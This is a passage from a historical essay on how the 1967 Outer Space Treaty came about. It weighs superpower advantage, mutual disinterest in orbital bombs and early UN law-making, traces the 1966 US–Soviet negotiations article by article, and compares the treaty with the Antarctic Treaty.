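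Now suppose one state leads, so its weapon is worth 7 to it and the laggard's is worth only 1. The laggard won't give up 2 to gain 1. The table shows the results, with a ban worth 0 to each side.

| Situation | What happens without a ban | View of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, weapons cost 2 | Both deploy, and each gets −2 | Both prefer it |
| One side leads, weapons cost 2 | Only the leader deploys, and gets 7 − 2 = 5 | The leader refuses it |
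| Weapons cost 8 | Nobody deploys, even a leader | It costs nothing |
| The leader expects three later rounds at parity, weapons cost 2 | The leader gets 5 now and −2 three times, so 5 − 6 = −1 | The leader accepts a lasting ban now |

At parity a ban helps both sides, but each would gain by secretly breaking it, so they need some way of catching cheats. When weapons cost 8, neither side is tempted to cheat and the ban hardly needs checking. The 1963 arrangement looks most like this case, because the officials thought the weapon poor and did without inspectors. The Joint Chiefs were in effect arguing that the cost would fall. If it had fallen to 2, keeping the promise would have begun to require a sacrifice.

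The bottom row shows why a leader might lock in a ban early, but that result is easily reversed. If the leader expects only two later rounds at parity, deploying yields 5 − 4 = 1, so it prefers to deploy. The leader must also believe that it could not get a ban later. Both sides would want a ban at parity, so a leader that could count on getting one then would take its 5 first and sign afterwards. Accepting limits early makes sense only if weapons already in orbit would be very hard to negotiate away.

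American planners reasoned in a similar way, though without the numbers. The Office of the Historian's *Planning Implications for National Security of Outer Space in the 1970s* gives a government committee's conclusions, based on the situation in 1963. The committee wanted the United States to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit as long as the Soviet Union did the same, because it saw no reason to open a new area of military competition with new risks and costs. But if the United States developed an orbital weapon that "promised to alter the military situation radically in our favor", the committee thought the government should consider deploying it, unless a binding agreement forbade this. The committee did not expect any such weapon, but its advice suggests that American restraint depended on there being little to gain, and that a large enough lead would have put that restraint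 in doubt.

### Some officers wanted the bombs

Critics of the sceptics reply that restraint was a choice. Both countries spent money on orbital weapons, and some senior officers wanted to go further. In 1958 two American generals, Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt, pressed for research on bombardment from orbit, arguing that the Soviets might already be doing it. Donald Quarles, by then deputy secretary of defense, told the Air Force it was "out of line" and forbade it to include orbital bombing in its plans. Preliminary studies went ahead anyway. RAND spent two years studying orbital bombardment, and the Air Force examined several kinds of armed satellite. In the Soviet Union, the three FOBS designs competed for years, and the government paraded two of the rockets through Red Square.

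Neither government gave up an orbital bomb that was ready to deploy. The American half of this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a study is an inexpensive way to hedge against surprise and no American bombardment satellite got beyond the design stage. The Soviets did build a weapon, but they could claim that the treaty allowed them to keep it.

The critics are right, though, that officials had to reject the weapon. The generals thought it was worth pursuing, and engineers might have solved some of its problems with government funding. The officials who refused had political reasons as well as technical ones. In 1958 the Pentagon's research agency had the Air Force stop calling its military satellites a "Weapons System", so that other governments would have less reason to protest when the satellites passed overhead. The new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned that each space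 weapon would lead to another to counter it, and did not want either side "to embark on this grim game". That warning supports the sceptics' main point, because the agency expected the Soviets to respond to any American weapon and so saw no lasting gain in going first.

Mutual fear explains only part of what happened in October 1963, because the superpowers did not fully control the timing. At the meeting on October 8, a State Department official told his colleagues that Mexico and Canada would probably introduce a resolution whether or not the United States did. Paul Nitze, representing the Defense Department, wanted to coordinate with the Soviets to better control the debate.

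## Third view: early law-making by many states did the work

Mexico and Canada could press the superpowers over bombs in orbit in October 1963 because UN members had by then been debating space for five years. In *The Province of All Mankind*, the historian Stephen Buono makes the fullest case that this debate produced the Outer Space Treaty. He compares the effort to tipping over a vending machine, which takes many small pushes. The pushes included putting NASA under civilian control, founding COPUOS, banning nuclear tests in space and passing a series of UN resolutions. Together they built a consensus about acceptable behavior in space, which governments made binding in 1967.

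Some of the ideas were older than the Cold War. In 1932 a Czechoslovak lawyer, Vladimir Mandl, published the first book on space law and argued that the area beyond the Earth was independent of state power. Lawyers were discussing this principle before anyone could reach space, so no leading power can have invented it. But this early discussion doesn't explain why governments later accepted the principle, since they often ignore lawyers' proposals.

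Buono concedes that the treaty did little to slow work on conventional space weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, and that restraint as a policy lasted only about a dozen years. He also cites a 1991 Russian military report that attributed the decline of FOBS to the weakness of American missile defences, not to international law. A very strong consensus should have held governments back from weapons that the treaty did not mention, but for the most part this one didn't.

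### Rules first or facts first

After Sputnik, many lawyers wanted basic rules for space immediately because governments had failed to put nuclear weapons under international control in the 1940s. The lawyers concluded from that failure that once a technology has developed far enough under national control, it is too late for law to regulate it.

Some early proposals for space law were extravagant. Andrew Haley, an American attorney and amateur rocket engineer, wanted an independent world authority to license every launch. William Hyman, a New York lawyer, wrote a "Magna Carta of Space" in 1961 that would have banned war in space forever, but few people took it seriously. The Institut de Droit International (1963), a society of international lawyers, was more practical. It called regulation urgent because technology was moving quickly, and listed principles for a treaty or declaration, beginning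 with a ban on claiming territory.

Several of the lawyers who preferred to wait worked for the American government. Chester Ward, the Navy's senior lawyer, wrote seven months before Sputnik that no legislature could draw up a highway code without knowing how cars and drivers perform. Loftus Becker, the State Department's legal adviser, thought that hurrying would cause conflict. Nobody had objected to Sputnik's flights overhead, and he favored letting events shape the law. John Johnson, NASA's lawyer, told Congress in March 1959 that eminent scholars had revised their recommendations several times in a few years, and he took this as a reason not to settle the question yet.

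Waiting for facts before making law favored the states with rockets, because their actions created the facts. The precedent that pleased Becker was one his own government badly wanted. But the atomic bomb was a poor example for those who opposed waiting, because talks on controlling it began early and still failed. The UN General Assembly took up atomic energy in January 1946, less than six months after Hiroshima, and that June the United States proposed international control. The Soviets rejected the plan, which would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were working, and went on building their own. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb at the time, so the failure also weakens Kennedy's claim.

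### A committee without the Soviets

In March 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that the United Nations ban military uses of space and set up an agency for cooperation there. It tied the ban to the closure of foreign military bases, which the United States would not accept. Five days later the president of the General Assembly, Leslie Munro of New Zealand, told American officials that the Soviets had nevertheless "captured the initiative" and that the United States needed new ideas soon. The American idea was a UN committee on space.

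The United States wanted the committee partly because it was behind. A National Security Council paper of that summer recommended that the country respond to the apparent Soviet lead by remaining the main advocate of peaceful uses. The following spring Dillon, an undersecretary of state, wrote that the country "currently suffers from technological disadvantages" in space but had a clear advantage in its willingness to support international control. Kennedy later argued that the United States needed a lead to influence the rules, whereas Eisenhower's officials hoped that making rules would make up for lacking one. Their approach may not have impressed many people. *The Province of All Mankind* reports that a 1959 US Information Agency study found that foreign audiences mostly associated space achievements with military power and paid much less attention to American proposals for control.

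The superpowers then quarrelled over who should sit on the committee. Valerian Zorin, the Soviet ambassador, wanted four members from the Soviet bloc, four from the West and three neutrals. His American counterpart, Henry Cabot Lodge, replied that there were no "two sides" to outer space and proposed eighteen members, few of them from the Soviet bloc. In November 1958 UN members chose the American proposal by 54 votes to 9. The Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, India and the United Arab Republic, a union of Egypt and Syria, refused to take part.

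The Americans had won the vote, but their committee was unlikely to make law without the only other country launching satellites. The General Assembly made COPUOS permanent in December 1959, but the committee did not hold its first full meeting until 1962. The Soviets had joined the year before, in Buono's view to resist American spy satellites. From then on the committee decided by consensus, so in principle any member could block a text.

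### From resolution 1721 to the treaty

On 20 December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted resolution 1721. Member states agreed that international law, including the UN Charter, applied in space, that every state was free to explore it, and that no state could claim territory there. They also asked governments to report their launches to the United Nations. Kolosov (1997), a Russian professor of international law, dates the codification of space law from this resolution.

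Two years later, the UN General Assembly adopted, again unanimously, the *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963), or resolution 1962. All nine of its principles reappear in the treaty, some almost word for word.

| Subject | Principle in the 1963 Declaration | Article of the 1967 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration for everyone's benefit | 1 | I |
| Freedom to explore and use space | 2 | I |
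| No national claims to territory | 3 | II |
| International law applies | 4 | III |
| States answer for all their national activities, including private ones | 5 | VI |
| Regard for others, and consultation before harmful experiments | 6 | IX |
| A state keeps jurisdiction over objects on its registry | 7 | VIII |
| Launching states are liable for damage | 8 | VII |
| Astronauts are "envoys of mankind" and must receive help | 9 | V |

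Article IV's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit came from resolution 1884. *The 1967 Outer Space Treaty* (1967) refers to both resolutions in its preamble. The treaty mainly added binding force and rules for the Moon and other celestial bodies, where states may not build military bases or test weapons. With so much already settled, the superpowers' 1966 drafts agreed on about 80 percent of the contents, as the American negotiator Arthur Goldberg remembered it.

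This is good evidence that the law-making of the early 1960s mattered, but weaker evidence that many states did it. *Unstealing the Sky* (van Eijk, 2022) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Declaration between themselves, in secret, while the Americans consulted a group of about twelve friendly governments. In the summer of 1963, a State Department memorandum by Cleveland and Meeker, *Further Approach to Soviets on Outer Space Legal Questions*, recommended taking an American paper privately to the Soviets before COPUOS met in September. Parts of that paper ended up in the Declaration.

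The memorandum also shows how other governments could influence the superpowers without drafting anything. Cleveland and Meeker noted that UN members wanted the superpowers to try again for an agreement, and the two men wanted to be able to say publicly that the United States had done so. They also worried that if the United States did nothing, the committee's Austrian chairman, Franz Matsch, might propose compromises "which would not be in our interest." Smaller states had little control over the wording, but they put pressure on the superpowers to reach an agreement.

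### Nobody knew who would reach the Moon first

The political scientist Oran Young gave a more general reason for making rules early. In *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989), he argued that governments find it easier to agree on fair rules when they are unsure how the rules will affect them. He took this idea, the "veil of uncertainty", from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. A government that cannot tell whether it will be strong or weak in twenty years has a reason to choose a rule it would accept either way. The effects of a rule are harder to predict when it is general and meant to last.

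The ban on claiming the Moon fits this view well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a ban the first country to land takes the best territory and gains 6, while its rival is shut out and loses 8. With a ban, each gains 1. A country whose chance of landing first is *p* can expect 6*p* − 8(1 − *p*), or 14*p* − 8, without the ban. It prefers the ban if this is less than 1, which is true when *p* is below about 64 percent. At even odds, both countries expect −1 without a ban, so both want one. A country that is 90 percent sure of landing first expects 4.6 without a ban, so it prefers not to have one.

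In December 1963, neither superpower could be sure of landing people on the Moon first, and both accepted the ban. By 1966, after the first robotic soft landings, American officials worried that astronauts might reach the Moon before governments made the ban binding. On Young's reasoning, they were right to hurry, because a landing would end the uncertainty about who would be first.

By contrast, both sides knew early on that the United States had more to gain from spy satellites, and they never agreed on a rule for them. Young's argument therefore supports making rules early, but it gives no special role to the United Nations, since two rivals unsure who would gain more could reach the same bargain on their own.

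### What developing countries won

Most developing countries had no doubt about which countries would reach space first, and they feared that those countries would divide it up as Europeans had divided Africa. Developing countries were also becoming a majority in the UN, which grew from 82 members in 1958 to 123 in 1967. Most of the new members had recently been colonies.

In 1958 Chile and Italy proposed free use of space "under international control". India wanted binding rules against pollution, because one state's negligence might harm everybody. During the treaty talks the United Arab Republic asked the space powers to promise facilities to countries without space programmes, and India called it "disastrous" that the weapons ban left out conventional weapons. President Tubman of Liberia wanted to stop space exploration for up to ten years. The only binding obligation to come out of these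 proposals was a weak duty to avoid harmful contamination.

The developing countries' clearest success was moving a phrase from the preamble into the treaty's binding provisions. The Declaration's preamble had already expressed the belief that exploration should benefit states "irrespective of their degree of economic or scientific development." The Soviets put similar words in the preamble of their draft treaty. A preamble can help lawyers interpret a text but creates no obligations itself. Brazil insisted on having the words in Article I. Van Eijk counts these nine words as the developing countries' only successful contribution to the treaty.

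Buono also credits poorer states with the ban on territorial claims and the reference to the UN Charter. But UN members had already agreed to both in resolution 1721, and both superpowers included the ban in their own drafts, so poorer states don't seem to have had to fight for either.

Even in Article I, the phrase had little practical effect. Governments agreed that exploration should benefit all countries, but they did not settle what any country owed another. Senator J. William Fulbright had the impression that poorer countries expected to use American communications satellites without charge, but the treaty gave them no such right. As van Eijk complains, lawyers now treat the freedom to use space as a rule and fair sharing as an aspiration.

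Developing countries also had few seats on COPUOS, where the drafting took place. Posey's *The Aftermath of the Artemis Accords* counts eleven of them among its 28 members. Four members were African, although African states made up about a third of the United Nations. Van Eijk found that Morocco and Sierra Leone each spoke once between 1958 and 1974, and that Chad never spoke. The United States could also keep a subject off the agenda. After an American plan to scatter tiny copper needles in orbit angered astronomers, the State Department told its delegates to prevent discussion of space "pollution". When the Soviets suggested describing space as an "environment" in the Declaration, the United States refused.

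### If one superpower had refused

A vote on nuclear weapons suggests what would have happened to the space Declaration if a superpower had opposed it. In November 1961 the General Assembly declared, by 55 votes to 20 with 26 abstentions, that using nuclear weapons violated the UN Charter. The United States voted against. Two years later, just before adopting the space Declaration, the UN General Assembly (1963) asked the disarmament conference in Geneva to study whether to hold a meeting to sign a ban. The meeting never took place, and the nuclear powers went on planning to use their weapons if they had to.

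Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee warned at the time that states that voted against a resolution on a Cold War dispute would not accept it as law. India's delegate told COPUOS in 1962 that nobody could implement a solution that either space power rejected, but added that other countries were "equally interested".

In the autumn of 1965, nearly two years after the Declaration was adopted, COPUOS's legal subcommittee met in New York to discuss rescuing astronauts and paying for damage, but made almost no progress. In a report released by the NRO, the American delegation blamed the Soviets' unwillingness to reach new agreements with the United States during the Vietnam War. Neither the Declaration nor the wishes of other members could change that. But when the Soviets were ready to negotiate again in 1966, both sides could start from wording they had already accepted in the Declaration, which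 is probably why they needed only months to finish the treaty.

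## Who got what in the Outer Space Treaty

Sixty governments, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Outer Space Treaty on 27 January 1967. American astronauts did not land on the Moon until July 1969, so the landing cannot explain the treaty. On the day of the signing, it was not certain that Americans would get there first. *The Province of All Mankind* notes that three astronauts died that day in a fire during a launch rehearsal for Apollo 1, and that NASA then flew no crews for twenty months.

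The table compares the main rules with the three kinds of lead that a superpower might have held at the time.

| Date | Rule | Ahead in public firsts | Ahead in useful military satellites | Ahead in overall capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1957 | Governments tolerate Sputnik's overflights | Soviet Union | Neither had any | Unclear: bigger Soviet rockets, richer American economy |
| December 1961 | Resolution 1721: free exploration, no territorial claims | Soviet Union, with the first person in orbit | United States, with Corona | Unclear: more American satellites, bigger Soviet rockets |
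| October and December 1963 | Resolution 1884 against bombs in orbit, then the Declaration of principles | Soviet Union, with the first woman in orbit | United States, though Soviet spy satellites were flying | United States, narrowly |
| December 1966 to January 1967 | Outer Space Treaty | Neither clearly | Both had them, with longer American experience | United States, probably |
| July 1969 | No new rule | United States, with the first people on the Moon | Both had them | United States |

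No single figure measures overall capacity, so the last column is a judgement. By 1966, both countries were achieving public firsts. A Soviet craft made the first soft landing on the Moon that February, and another was the first to orbit it in April. American Gemini astronauts were the first to dock two craft in orbit.

The United States had wanted much of the treaty well before it could claim to be ahead in space. *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967) reprints a proposal Eisenhower made to the General Assembly in September 1960. He asked states to make no claims to celestial bodies, to keep warlike activities off them and to put no weapons of mass destruction in orbit. He also wanted the United Nations to verify every launch, but the treaty contains no such provision.

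### From a Texas ranch to the White House

In December 1965 Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told the General Assembly that the world would need a treaty on the Moon within a few years. Less than two months later, the Soviets landed a spacecraft there. On 7 May 1966 President Lyndon Johnson called for a treaty to keep the Moon free of territorial claims and weapons of mass destruction. He wanted "our astronauts and those of other nations" to be free to do scientific work there, which suggests that he was thinking partly of what might happen if Soviet cosmonauts landed first.

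Goldberg took a twelve-point outline to the Soviet mission on 11 May and reproduced it in his letter introducing the United Nations' *Draft Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* (1966). The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 30 May with four principles, most of them close to Johnson's. Each government then sent the United Nations a full draft dated 16 June. In *The USSR and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* (1997), Kolosov says the Soviet draft came a day earlier, perhaps because the UN did not issue the American one until 17 June. He sees the two drafts as evidence that the superpowers were racing to make law as well as to reach the Moon.

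The Soviets at first wanted to wait for the General Assembly in the autumn, but changed their minds on 17 June. The legal subcommittee of COPUOS began work in Geneva on 12 July. It held fifteen meetings by 4 August, according to the United Nations' *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966), and met again in New York in September. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Goldberg to settle quickly. Rusk wanted to show that the superpowers could cooperate despite the Vietnam War, and to finish before anyone complicated the treaty by raising communications satellites.

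By late September the talks had stalled over a Soviet demand about stations for tracking satellites. The State Department's *Memorandum for President Johnson* reports that on 4 October the Soviets accepted two important American compromises and offered new wording on other clauses, including tracking. *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, written by Johnson's national security adviser, relays Goldberg's view that the Soviets wanted a good atmosphere for Gromyko's meeting with the president on 10 October. If Goldberg was right, the timing of that meeting helped produce the treaty, along with whatever part the balance of power played.

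Some legal problems were still open on 30 November, according to the Office of the Historian. Johnson announced agreement on 8 December, and the General Assembly endorsed the text on 19 December without a formal vote.

### What each side asked for

The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space. India, Austria, Japan, France and Mexico supported the wider scope, and some delegates argued that several articles would hardly work if they applied only on the Moon. The Americans accepted the wider scope early in the Geneva talks. In return, the Soviets agreed to consider American provisions on reporting and access that their own draft lacked.

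The American draft banned weapons of mass destruction only "on or near a celestial body", so it would not have covered a bomb circling the Earth. The Soviet draft introduced the ban on bombs in Earth orbit, now the treaty's best-known rule. The United States had supported the same ban in the non-binding resolution of 1963 and readily accepted it again. An article from the time, reprinted by The Foreign Service Journal (2017), describes the orbital ban, the ban on lunar bases and the right to visit other countries' facilities as going beyond the State Department's initial planning. However, Goldberg's outline of 11 May already included versions of the last two.

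Article II, the least contentious article, bars states from appropriating any part of space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. The two drafts worded the rule almost identically, and delegates debated it for only a few minutes. Since both governments wanted the rule, its adoption is weak evidence of either one's power. The delegates did not settle whether a country that cannot own lunar ground may still mine it. The French delegate thought the freedom to "use" space included extracting minerals, and Dembling and Arons believed most delegations agreed with him.

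The Soviets had made their real concession on private activity in 1963. Their 1962 draft declaration would have let only states operate in space, which would have shut out Comsat, the American communications satellite company. Kolosov lists this among three Soviet proposals that were left out of the 1963 Declaration. The compromise allowed private activity but made governments responsible for it. In 1966 the Soviets included the compromise in their draft treaty. The Americans had no such article in theirs, but accepted it after changing "bodies corporate" to "entities". Under Article VI, a company needs its government's "authorization and continuing supervision" to operate in space.

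The hardest dispute was over tracking stations. A satellite in low orbit passes out of range of any one ground station within minutes, so a country that wants to follow its satellites closely needs stations around the world. The United States had built many of its stations through agreements with friendly governments. The Soviets wanted a rule that a country could refuse all foreign stations on its territory, but if it let one country build a station, it would have to offer the same right to any other space power that asked.

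Goldberg objected that this would burden only the countries that cooperated. Twelve other delegations supported him, including Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which had their own agreements with the United States. The Soviets offered to pay the host country's expenses, but this did not persuade the other delegations. On 22 September Rusk told Soviet diplomats that if they insisted on full equality, the superpowers might be the only two countries to sign. Gromyko answered that the Americans needed to "show more imagination".

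The Soviets eventually gave way. Article X requires a country only to consider requests "on a basis of equality", and leaves the terms to the governments concerned. *The Province of All Mankind* suggests that the Soviets saw their position was hopeless and also disliked the idea of American stations on Soviet soil. The American advantage here depended on having allies and on those allies' refusal to give up control of their territory.

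The Americans conceded more on reporting. Their draft would have required a state working on a celestial body to report promptly to the UN secretary-general and publish its findings. The Soviets wanted reporting to be voluntary. Under Article XI, states agree to inform the secretary-general, the public and scientists "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", which leaves governments a lot of room to withhold information. The weaker wording may also have suited the Americans by then, because once the treaty covered all of space, a strict duty to report would have raised awkward questions about spy satellites.

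The last major argument was about visits to bases on the Moon. The Americans wanted every station and vehicle there to be open "at all times" to other countries working on celestial bodies. The Soviets accepted open access in principle, but wanted it to be reciprocal, with the two sides agreeing on the time of each visit. Several delegations worried that a government could avoid inspection by never asking to inspect anyone else. Canada and Italy raised the problem of countries that had no lunar base to open in return.

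Goldberg accepted the word "reciprocity" on the understanding that a state could refuse a visitor only if the visitor's country had first refused one of its own. He also dropped "at all times" after the Japanese and Italian delegates proposed safeguards for astronauts' safety and the normal running of a base. The Soviets dropped their demand for prior agreement. Article XII requires visitors to give reasonable advance notice so that the two sides can consult and take precautions. Goldberg later told senators that this gave the host no veto, but the text does not say so explicitly.

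The Americans also gave up two smaller points. They had wanted to let states take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but the treaty has no procedure for settling disputes. They had also wanted a membership rule that would probably have excluded Communist China and East Germany. The treaty is open to every state, as the Soviets wanted, although the Americans said that joining a treaty with a government did not mean recognizing it.

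Dembling and Arons trace most of the wording of Articles I, II, III, VI and VII to the Soviet draft. Both were NASA lawyers, and Dembling was a member of the American delegation, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the Soviet share. However, much of that wording came from the 1963 Declaration, which the superpowers had drafted together, so the Soviets often supplied the wording for rules they had not invented.

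### What Article IV bans and what it allows

Article IV has two paragraphs that differ in scope. The first applies throughout space, but only to nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. States may not put these weapons in orbit around the Earth, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way. The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction, but the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* gives the common understanding as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

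The second paragraph covers every kind of weapon but applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies. States must use them "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and may not build military bases, installations or fortifications, test weapons, or hold military manoeuvres there.

| Activity | In orbit | On the Moon and other celestial bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Placing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Banned | Banned |
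| Placing conventional weapons | Allowed | Banned in effect by the peaceful-purposes rule |
| Testing conventional weapons | Allowed | Banned |
| Building military bases | Allowed | Banned |
| Using soldiers for scientific work | Allowed | Allowed |

A government could therefore put a satellite armed with a gun, a conventional explosive or a laser into orbit without breaking Article IV. It could also build ground-based missiles to destroy satellites. A nuclear missile may pass through space on its way to a target because it isn't stationed there, and American officials took much the same view of FOBS. However, Article III applies the UN Charter to space, so using a weapon against another country's satellite would raise the same legal questions as attacking its ships.

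The word "such" limits the treaty's weapons ban. The United Nations' *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1966) includes a note to its record of the endorsing resolution, correcting "station weapons in outer space" to "station such weapons in outer space". Without "such", the clause could have banned stationing any weapon anywhere in space. The omission was almost certainly a slip, since the 1963 resolution also had "such weapons" and neither superpower had proposed a general ban.

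India, Iran, Japan, Brazil and Mexico were among the delegations that asked why the treaty required only celestial bodies to be used for peaceful purposes, and Mongolia shared India's complaint about conventional weapons. The Soviet delegate replied that the question of using space exclusively for peaceful purposes would be left for later. The negotiating record shows that delegates knew both superpowers already had military satellites in orbit and chose to leave the subject to disarmament talks. That makes it hard to believe, as some analysts argue, that the treaty's repeated references to peace imply a ban on all weapons in space.

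The two sides argued over what the military could do on the Moon. The Soviets wanted to ban military equipment there, calling its use a loophole. The Americans replied that military research had produced much of the equipment for exploring space, including the rockets that carried astronauts. They won that point, and in exchange accepted the Soviet proposal to ban military "installations" as well as bases and fortifications, although they thought "installations" was too vague.

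The right of inspection in Article XII applies only on celestial bodies. India suggested extending it to platforms in space, but other delegations do not seem to have taken up the idea. Governments could therefore inspect the Moon, where there was nothing to inspect, but not satellites, which were much more likely to carry a weapon.

At the signing, Johnson called the treaty the first firm step towards "keeping outer space free forever from the implements of war", according to Atomic Archive's *Remarks at the Signing of the Treaty on Outer Space* (1967). "First step" was fair, since the treaty did ban one class of weapons from orbit, but his description gave little idea of how many weapons it still allowed.

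### Reassuring the Senate

The United States needed the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting to ratify the treaty. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings in March and April 1967, senators wanted to know whether the treaty would stop the United States from spying by satellite, and whether Americans could inspect Soviet satellites for bombs. The answer to both was no. Strom Thurmond of South Carolina thought the treaty would be no more than a scrap of paper to the Soviets.

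Senators J. William Fulbright and Albert Gore asked whether the promise that exploration would benefit all countries might oblige the United States to share its communications satellites, including those for defence. Goldberg answered that Article I stated general goals and that any sharing would need a separate agreement. The committee recorded its understanding that the United States would still decide how to share the results of its space programme.

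General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, assured the committee that the treaty would not stop American military work in space. He expected that work to grow, because the country would need better reconnaissance to check Soviet compliance and more research on anti-satellite weapons to counter the conventional weapons that the treaty allowed. He saw some value in a formal promise, since a state thinking of breaking it would have to consider world opinion.

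Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense, admitted that the Soviets could put a few nuclear weapons in orbit without the Americans knowing. He argued, as Kennedy's advisers had in 1963, that so few would not be a serious threat.

On 25 April the Senate approved the treaty 88 to 0. Buono cautions against reading the result as wholehearted support, since no senator wanted to cast the only vote against a ban on nuclear weapons in space. Still, the testimony shows that the treaty was acceptable because it would restrict American plans so little, and officials had defended it largely on that ground.

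### How the treaty fares on the four tests

The United States was probably ahead in overall space capacity by December 1966, and it had flown spy satellites for longer than the Soviet Union. But it had no clear lead in publicly known space firsts, and most of the treaty's principles dated from 1961 to 1963, when the Soviets led in human spaceflight.

The treaty mostly followed American wishes, but it followed Soviet wishes about equally well, so the United States surely did not dictate its terms. The Americans got what they wanted on tracking stations and military equipment. The Soviets got a wider scope, weaker reporting requirements and open membership. Both sides compromised on visits to bases.

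The United States gave up very little in weapons by agreeing to the treaty. In September 1962, according to the NRO, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric said publicly that the country had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. He feared that an American programme would do more than anything else to encourage a Soviet one. The United States also gave up claims to the Moon, but there is no sign that Johnson's government wanted lunar territory. The weapons ban was more like insurance against Soviet weapons in orbit than a limit the leading power placed on itself.

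*The Province of All Mankind* records no breach of the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, and the treaty spread well beyond its first signatories. It had 92 parties in June 1997, according to *Negotiating Issues in Forming the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* (Dembling, 1997). The ban therefore survived both the growth of the American lead and the end of the Soviet Union. Its survival would be more impressive if governments had badly wanted to put nuclear weapons in orbit.

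American power explains the outcome on tracking stations better than the other views do. It also helps explain why a ban on spy satellites never came up in 1966, since the United States had already won that argument in practice. It poorly explains why the Americans accepted a Soviet draft with a wider scope than their own, or why they started asking for these rules in 1960.

The view that neither rival had anything to gain fits Article IV closely. The superpowers banned the weapon that their planners thought poor, kept the options that looked useful and saw no need for inspectors in orbit. That view does not easily explain why they argued for months over tracking stations and visits to the Moon. Those disputes were about which countries had to help others and whose buildings could be inspected, and had little to do with bombs.

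Early law-making explains the speed of the talks, much of the treaty's wording, and why countries outside the Soviet bloc could help to widen its scope. The complaints about conventional weapons show the weakness of this explanation, because other governments did not get what they asked for when both superpowers opposed it.

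## The Antarctic Treaty as a comparison

Seven years before the Outer Space Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries agreed to keep Antarctica free of weapons. Like space, the continent was remote and had no settled population, and no country had profited from military spending there. Unlike space, much of it was already claimed by Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped, and in February 1952 Argentine forces fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The superpowers made no claims and recognized none, but reserved the right to make their own later.

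Antarctica is a good test of Kennedy's claim because the United States tried twice to settle the continent's future. It failed in 1948, when it was far ahead of the Soviet Union there, but its second attempt, in 1958, succeeded after that lead had shrunk.

### A shrinking lead

In the southern summer of 1946–47, the US Navy sent 13 ships and about 4,700 men to Antarctica in Operation Highjump, the largest Antarctic expedition up to then. The Navy wanted to train in polar conditions and strengthen the basis for an American territorial claim. Its aircraft took about 70,000 photographs, but mapmakers could make little use of most of them until a smaller expedition surveyed reference points on the ground the following summer.

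The Soviet Union at that time had a whaling fleet in Antarctic waters but no station on land. Robert Murphy, a senior State Department official, thought it might simply have lacked the means. In January 1958 he warned the Joint Chiefs that this period was probably over, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958).

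The change came with the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, the research programme that also gave the superpowers a reason to launch satellites. Twelve countries worked in Antarctica. The United States ran seven stations, including one at the South Pole and one shared with New Zealand. The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958) counted five Soviet bases, with a sixth on the way, and ranked the Soviet effort second to the American one. All the Soviet bases were in the sector that Australia claimed. The agency had no evidence of Soviet military interest beyond the possible value of the scientific data, and thought it unlikely that the Soviets would test missiles or base submarines there.

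### Why the plan of 1948 failed

In August 1948 the State Department suggested to the seven countries with claims in Antarctica that they settle their disputes through "some form of internationalisation", in the words of the newspaper report *Eight Power Control Of Antarctica Proposed By America*. The United States would have been the eighth power, and the Soviet Union would not have taken part.

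Chile rejected the American plan for joint rule of Antarctica. In *The Ambassador in Chile (Bowers) to the Secretary of State*, Bowers (1948) reported that the Chileans cited Spitsbergen, the Arctic archipelago that ended up under Norwegian sovereignty, as an example of joint rule failing. Argentina also rejected the plan, the Grey River Argus reported that October in *Control Of Antarctic* (1948). Britain was willing to accept it, and Australia and New Zealand did not object. But by November, according to Douglas (1948), the American ambassador in London, a British official was wondering whether the Americans had lost enthusiasm for their own plan.

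Highjump had shown less than two years earlier that no other country could match the United States on the ice. That advantage did not help, because the plan required friendly governments to share land they considered theirs, and the United States could not acceptably use its ships and aircraft to force them.

Chile's reply also contained a more practical idea, developed by the Chilean jurist Julio Escudero. Governments would exchange scientific data and declare that new bases and expeditions could not strengthen anyone's future claim. American officials took up the idea and gave Chile a draft of a temporary arrangement in January 1950, as the U.S. Department of State recorded.

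In June 1950 the Soviet government sent several of the countries concerned a memorandum, which *Notes and Reviews* reproduces. The Soviets said they would not recognize as legal any decision about Antarctica "taken without their participation". They based their right to take part on the voyage of Fabian von Bellingshausen, a Russian naval officer who had sailed around the continent in 1819–21. They had no stations there in 1950 and little means of enforcing the demand, but eight years later they had five stations.

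### The Americans change their offer

When the National Security Council (1958) discussed Antarctica on 6 March, the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of any joint administration and to claim territory quickly, including the one large sector that nobody had claimed. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, said he had first favored both. He had changed his mind because other governments would not support excluding the Soviets and he saw no way to push them out without force. When Admiral Arleigh Burke argued the Joint Chiefs' case, Eisenhower replied that Burke had not dealt with this point.

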